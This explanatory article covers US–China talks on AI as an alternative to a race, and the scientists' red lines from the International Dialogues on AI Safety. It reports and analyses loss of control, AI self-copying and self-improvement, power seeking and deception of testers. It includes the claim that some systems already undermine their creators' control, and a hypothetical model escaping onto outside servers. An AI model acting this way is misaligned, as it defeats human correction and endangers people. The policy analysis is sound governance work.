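# Proposals for US–China cooperation on AI as an alternative to a race

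## The argument for racing and the case for cooperation

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI). The journalist Yi-Ling Liu recounts in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) that American officials and executives began to describe the two countries as racing after China's State Council announced in 2017 its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Race hawks hold that the United States must reach the most advanced AI before China does and should not accept limits that slow it down. Their critics propose that the two countries talk, agree on limits and check each other's compliance.

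Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II covers unofficial talks between scientists, scholars or former officials, who cannot commit their governments. The United States and China have tried both. Their governments have discussed AI since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and Chinese and Western scientists meet in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time or close to it. Critics of racing worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Many hawks have preferred export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and do not require Beijing's consent. The Biden administration imposed sweeping US controls in October 2022.

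Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI far beyond them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), so a US government statement about SI may concern ordinary software.

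### The hawks' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Reduced to its steps, it runs as follows:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. China will compete for it in earnest.
3. No agreement to hold back could be enforced, because cheating would pay too well.
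4. The United States must therefore get there first, and by a wide margin.

The Trump administration makes a looser case for racing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries an epigraph in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. According to the plan's opening lines, reprinted in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* (2026) states, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

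The argument for racing does not depend on a single decisive breakthrough, and Liu describes hawks as divided over whether to expect one. Biden's advisers feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently, so they tried to deny China chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, wanted the whole world, including Chinese developers, to use American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An objection that defeats Aschenbrenner's argument may therefore not apply to Sacks's.

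### What the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, a US-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. He argued that superintelligent systems would do military research so fast that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI began to improve itself rapidly. He thought the leading country could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before the rival could use them.

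Critics doubt that the lead would be so large or last so long. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). An article in Lawfare, a US site on national-security law, argues that AI knowledge leaks and rivals copy it quickly. Alvin Graylin, in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), notes that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones. He adds that four of the six most-used models on one April 2026 leaderboard were Chinese, though this is weak evidence here, since users pick cheap models for reasons unrelated to military power.

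Supporters of racing can accept all of Graylin's numbers, because their argument concerns a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In that jump, a gap of a few months, which is harmless today, would become the gap between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner also considered copying. He thought China could easily steal what it needed from American laboratories, and concluded that the laboratories needed far better security.

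In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but they argue that the larger the advantage, the more dangerous it is to race for it. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack American data centers and chip plants before the work was finished. The makers of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces also could not survive losing control of it.

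Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, give reasons to doubt that such an attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at speed. Aschenbrenner's lead of a few months would be decisive only in that situation, so hawks who rely on such a lead cannot easily dismiss the danger.

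### What China is after

In 2024, Aschenbrenner urged Americans to plan for a full-scale Chinese effort to build AGI once China's leaders recognized its importance, though he did not claim that China was already racing. He argued that China could make adequate chips, and said it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke replied in The Wire China (2025) that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority and instead wanted factories and firms to adopt AI, to move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The most dangerous fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting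 dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Funding and computing power are better evidence than speeches. Liu finds no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, as a state project on the American model would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

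That restraint may reflect scarcity as well as choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A hawk may therefore fairly ask what China would do with more chips, especially now that Washington has loosened its controls to allow some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. They also limit their claim about China to how it talks and behaves in public. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring paths to it.

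Liu's article is largely about who profits from the race story. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Such a motive is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A more serious worry is that telling the story could make it true. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

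### Whether an agreement could hold

Even if China is open to limits, Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty "fanciful" because of what a country could gain by cheating. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret program to build more would have changed little. An agreement to hold back on superintelligence would lack that protection. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that secretly broke the agreement could pull ahead before the other responded, and each side would be tempted to break it first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also contains arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, along with proposals for new forms of governance in its place.

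Katzke and Futerman answer that hawks demand more certainty than a treaty needs. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control usually fails over inspection, because checks thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. A treaty on all AI would fail for this reason, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. A project to build superintelligence would be easier to distinguish from other AI work. With present methods it needs enormous data centers, which intelligence agencies can already observe from outside. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls on the chips could provide more information.

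That reply depends heavily on the qualifier "with present methods." Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or make it much more efficient. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. An agreement that relies on monitoring large data centers may therefore work for a time and then stop working, which would only postpone the hawks' objection on this point.

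### The use of a lead

Aschenbrenner thought winning was also the safe course. With a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with two years it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months to make sure its systems were safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could ask China to accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

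The plan depends on China letting the United States get that far and on an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such a government. They think a race would leave less time for safety research, draw money away from it and encourage secrecy. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system would also hold a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, which could threaten the democracy the race is meant to protect.

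In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. This was a small test of whether the United States would use its lead to make time for safety. When asked about it the next day, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. A hawk could say that it was too early to use the lead this way, but it is hard to know what would justify doing so if a request from the leading developers does not.

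### A two-player example

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of game the two countries are playing. Each country chooses to race or to hold back, and the table below gives illustrative payoffs for one of them. In the last column, racing can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20. The probability of catastrophe is 0.25 if one country races and 0.30 if both do.

| Outcome for one country | No catastrophe risk | With catastrophe risk |
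|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 | 10 − (0.25 × 20) = 5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 − (0.30 × 20) = −3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 − (0.25 × 20) = −5 |

Without the catastrophe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back still does better by racing.

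Once the catastrophe is counted, racing against a restrained rival yields 5, less than the 6 from holding back. Racing against a racing rival yields −3, which is still better than the −5 from holding back. Each side therefore wants to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and consider it the right model of a race to superintelligence. The two sides can still be trapped in a race, because neither gains by stopping alone. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

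If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 6*p* − 5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect", but their payoffs favor restraint more. Their table reverses the usual order of the payoffs for outcomes in which only one side races. Read as their text requires, it makes restraint the better choice whenever *p* is above one-ninth.

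Hawks can dispute several of the example's assumptions, most obviously the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe subtracts 20 from each side's payoff, one side's racing must carry a risk above 0.20, or the prisoner's dilemma returns. The example also assumes that mutual restraint is perfectly safe and that catastrophe hurts both sides equally. Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that the survival of freedom is at stake will not value being left behind at 0. If the value is −20 before counting any catastrophe, each side would need to be about 96 percent sure that the other would hold back, which is a lot of confidence for inspections to provide. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that would rationally build superintelligence despite a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, because it saw a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build it.

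Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" amounts to a claim that one country racing far ahead is much safer than two closely matched countries racing. If the risk is 0.10 when one country races and stays at 0.30 when both do, racing alone is worth 8, so the United States has no reason to hold back. China, facing an American race, gets −2 if it gives way and −3 if it races, so it gives way, much as he predicted. But the margin is thin, and China races too if it rates being left behind at anything below −1 instead of 0.

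## Government talks and pledges, 2024 to 2026

If each country will hold back on AI only when it trusts the other to do the same, official talks are an obvious place to build that trust. Since 2024 the American and Chinese presidents have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not announced any limit on how capable either country's AI models may be.

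### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry, so the meeting was poorly suited to discussing weapons.

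The two sides issued no joint statement, and each published its own summary of the meeting. The White House wrote that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, reported "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, while the White House wrote of building a global consensus without naming any institution.

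The delegations evidently saw the purpose of the talks differently. Washington wanted to discuss how people build and use AI, including in China. Beijing was willing to, but also wanted to discuss American restrictions, the most important of which were the chip controls. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

The governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. They did co-sponsor each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, and the two presidents discussed AI themselves six months after Geneva.

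### The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to a machine. He presented the statement as a first principle the two governments could build on.

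By Sullivan's account, the pledge ruled out something that neither side was planning, so a skeptic may conclude that it was empty. It could still become hard to keep if automated forces become so fast that a government fears losing a war while it waits for a person to decide.

The pledge also marked a small change in China's position. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI, which also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but declined to endorse it. Two months later Xi agreed with Biden directly on human control over nuclear weapons. The presidents ruled out no specific uses of AI in the rest of the military, agreeing only to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

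The Lima sentence is easy to apply to a machine that launches missiles by itself, but much harder to apply to the way a government would probably use AI. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports that a hundred missiles are on their way. The president has perhaps ten minutes, believes the report and orders a retaliatory launch. The launch complies with the Lima wording because a human made the decision, even though a software error caused the war.

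The human may add little to the software's judgment, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the software never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 on an ordinary day, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, about ten alarms in eleven are genuine. To interpret an alarm, the president must therefore judge the political situation and know how often the software errs. Nobody can measure that error rate well, because no such attack has ever happened, so a president with ten minutes to decide is mostly approving the software's conclusion.

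The Lima pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could keep it and still use software instead of officers to assess warnings of an attack. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet duty officer in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. He had no authority to launch anything, but he judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. American policy was already broader than the pledge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover Petrov's job, and the Lima pledge has no equivalent wording.

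The presidents did not define "control" or explain whether "the decision to use" nuclear weapons includes the choice of targets, or launch authority that a leader delegates in advance. Neither government can check the other's compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command system, which engineers could change overnight. An inspector would have to examine the command network, which both countries keep secret because an enemy who understood it could try to disable it. For now, the best assurance of compliance is that few leaders would want to give this power away.

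### A dialogue led by trade officials

Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in New York that September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both men are also their countries' lead trade negotiators, and they discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) shows that China's commerce ministry announced the session in a single sentence, after a list of tariff and investment matters, and did not say what the two men had discussed.

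Diplomats and technology officials, by contrast, had led the Geneva talks. The new arrangement adds AI to meetings that both governments already attend regularly. It also means the people discussing AI safety are bargaining over tariffs and rare earths at the same time.

At the Washington summit on September 24, the presidents made the dialogue permanent and agreed on the incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council a year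 earlier that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally, which left little room for the UN-led system China had asked for in Geneva.

The incident channel is the most practical item so far, but the governments have published very little about it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

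Washington and Moscow made more specific commitments during the Cold War. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that in 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to open risk reduction centers in both capitals.

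AI incidents are harder to define than detonations. An incident might be a model copying itself onto outside servers or a cyberattack that no person ordered. The developer may notice it late and may not tell its own government. A government that finds out has reasons to keep quiet, since warning its rival would reveal a weakness in its models and perhaps a capability the rival did not know about.

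A government would have a stronger reason to speak up if it expected the harm to reach the other country anyway. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and began to disrupt American power stations, Washington would probably suspect the Chinese state, and Beijing could use the channel to deny it. A government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so to be believed, Beijing would have to add something that a guilty government would be unlikely to provide, such as the developer's logs or help in shutting the model down. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what evidence should accompany a warning, and they have announced no such agreement.

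It is also unclear whether they held the November session. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be more technical than anything they had announced. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Yonhap had taken the November deadline to mean the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But neither the Chinese readouts nor Bessent's later remarks mention a separate session or an exchange of testing methods.

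### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes two versions of the rule from him. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

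These are very different commitments. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, both navies would have to switch those guns to manual control, which the presidents probably did not intend. The second version is too loose. An officer who launched an operation could leave a swarm of drones to choose every target after that, because a human would have been "involved" in the launch.

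The official Chinese accounts contain neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what should happen and does not mention armed forces. The longer Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation, but it mentions no military pledge either.

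Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That is warmer than his comment in September but no more specific. The evidence for the military pledge is Bessent's interview. He may well have described the conversation accurately, since readouts often leave things out. But it would be hard to hold Beijing to a promise missing from its own accounts of the meeting.

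Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day, and the three presidents declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi could have asked Russia to join the Lima pledge. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the declaration's other main points as reform of the United Nations, more petroleum products and criticism of the International Criminal Court. None of these points concerns AI or human control over nuclear weapons.

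| Date and place | What the governments agreed or announced | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024, Geneva | AI brings both opportunities and risks | A joint statement; any specific step |
| November 16, 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems; a definition of control; a way to check |
| September 2026, New York | First session of a new AI dialogue, within trade talks | The content of the discussion |
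| September 24, 2026, Washington | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count; who staffs the channel; what follows an alert |
| November 19, 2026, Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military action | Any mention of this in the Chinese readouts; the meaning of "major" and "involved" |

### The value of the talks

Skeptics complain that such talks produce only words, and the right-hand column of the table is good evidence for that. Some supporters of arms control are impatient too. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the three presidents' statement on nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric." The AI pledges have not become more precise over time. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended Sullivan's first principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general.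 But the wording is now weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

Another objection is that Beijing can use the talks as leverage. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. It could treat the AI dialogue in the same way and demand advanced chips in return for attending. It brought up American restrictions in Geneva, and the dialogue is now part of a negotiation in which each side expects to trade concessions.

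So far Beijing seems to have gained little on chips. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later. Bessent said afterward that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He has an obvious interest in showing that the United States gave up nothing for the talks, but the November restrictions support his account. Beijing may still ask for more, because the two governments have yet to settle their tariff truce and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

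Some former American officials think regular contact between Washington and Beijing is worth having even without an agreement. One is Steve Kelly, who worked at the National Security Council. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which he co-wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that the two governments "need a habit of talking". In an emergency, officials who have already met will know whom to call and may find it easier to judge whether a warning is sincere.

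China's past conduct is a reason for caution. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link for years. Regular talks between trade officials might not survive a similar crisis. Still, the United States would lose very little from an unanswered call compared with the harm an answered one could prevent. The incident channel is therefore worth building, as long as the United States does not offer chips in exchange.

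The argument is weaker if the purpose is to end a race. In the two-player example above, each country holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A vague pledge should hardly change that estimate, because a government that meant to cheat would sign it as readily as one that meant to comply. A government would give better evidence by doing things a cheat would avoid, such as sharing honest test results for its strongest models or reporting an embarrassing incident before its rival discovered it.

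Neither government has publicly done either of these things, and nothing they have announced would slow the development of frontier models. Bessent sees no conflict between the talks and the race. In the interview where he described the military pledge, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Someone who favors racing could consistently support every commitment in the table.

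## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have been far more specific than their governments about what an agreement should forbid. In October 2023, seven months before the Geneva talks, four computer scientists convened Chinese and Western colleagues at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Their International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and each meeting has produced a joint statement.

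### Organizers and signatories

The Safe AI Forum, a US nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project of the research group FAR.AI and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The organizers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, whose grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

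IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories to the Oxford statement and 32 to the Shanghai statement. Participants do not have to sign. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, reported that only some of the participants at Ditchley Park signed.

Most signatories are professors, but some of the Chinese signatories are close to their government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set technical standards, signed in Shanghai. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Signatories from Western companies include Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks,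 an adviser to xAI. The lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and nobody with a current post in the US government or a Chinese ministry.

### The red lines

IDAIS (2023) published the Oxford statement on October 31, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centers and require independent audits of frontier developers. They asked those developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines", meaning behaviors or capabilities that are off limits for every AI system, but did not say what these should be. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies.

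The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied five. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement:** "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
2. **Power seeking:** "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
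3. **Assisting weapon development:** "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor should any system "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".
4. **Cyberattacks:** "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. **Deception:** "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

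The first, fourth and fifth lines forbid an ability. A system that could copy itself, for instance, would cross a line even if it never did so. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that has already escaped may be impossible to recall, but it requires someone to test for the ability in advance. The deception line protects those tests, because a model that can fool its testers could hide that it had crossed the other lines.

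### The Venice proposals

In September 2024 the scientists turned to enforcement in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which contains three proposals. The signatories asked governments to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

The first proposal is for emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would have an AI safety authority, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, warning signs that trigger a response. Over time the body could set standards, and countries could close their markets to companies that fail to meet them.

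The second is a safety assurance framework, under which developers must show their own government that their systems will not cross the red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

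Under this framework, the US and Chinese governments would each judge their own country's developers. Each would have reason to be lenient and to suspect the other of leniency. The third proposal addresses that problem with international funds for independent research into verification, so that countries could eventually check each other's claims. The scientists suggested research into audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, but did not claim that these methods were ready.

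### Self-improvement in 2026

The red line on self-improvement is directly relevant to how AI companies now work. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. The news digest X-Risk Daily reported that more than 800 AI agents were operating across Anthropic. The red line explicitly covers the creation of new systems, so its subject includes any of this code that helps build a more capable model.

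Whether it is a breach depends first on what counts as approval. Suppose AI writes 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains a laboratory's next model. Other AI systems check them all, and engineers read 20. The 980 changes that no engineer reads would be breaches if a person must approve each one, but not if managers' approval of the project is enough. The Beijing signatories did not specify which kind of approval they meant.

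The word "assistance" is even harder to interpret. If supplying chips and electricity counts as assistance, every laboratory complies. If people must contribute ideas or code, a laboratory moves closer to a breach each time its engineers hand another task to the model. The red line also concerns what a system is "able to" do, so a laboratory whose engineers approve every change could still be in breach if its model could make those changes without them.

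An AI agent may also divide a job among several copies of itself on servers that its developer controls. Read literally, the red line forbids this unless the user's general instruction counts as explicit approval. The more serious danger is a model that copies itself to computers where nobody can shut it down.

Under the Venice framework, national authorities would settle such questions. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that it will enforce the red lines, so for now each developer judges itself and could draw the lines differently from others. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for uncontrolled AI research and for self-replication, and a companion report tested 18 leading models against them, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

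The leading laboratories may already have crossed the line under a strict reading, though a loose reading would let them automate nearly everything and still comply. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. It might require a named person to approve each frontier training run and be able to stop it, and forbid models from copying themselves to computers outside their developer's control. This rule would permit AI-written code, but it would also let someone approve a training run that nobody understood, much as the Lima pledge would let a president relying on faulty software launch missiles.

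### Shanghai and London

The statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai mostly repeated earlier demands, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed it. Earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future risk, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety assurance from developers, research into safe-by-design systems, and global, verifiable red lines.

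The organizers describe the Shanghai red lines as actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines concerned abilities. Outsiders can verify actions more easily because actions leave evidence, but inspectors may find that evidence too late to prevent harm.

The fifth and newest statement came out of a meeting at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It is about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. All four founders signed it, along with other researchers, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text in English and Chinese.

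The signatories predicted that within a year people "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They noted that frontier models could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, although in two years AI had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work to outperforming them.

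Their main demand on cyberattacks is that governments and developers agree on levels of capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them. The signatories also asked for:

- stronger protection for hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure;
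- early access to new models for vetted defenders, and identity checks for users of the most dangerous ones;
- exchange of information about threats and software flaws between the leading AI countries;
- national capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks;
- removal of the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

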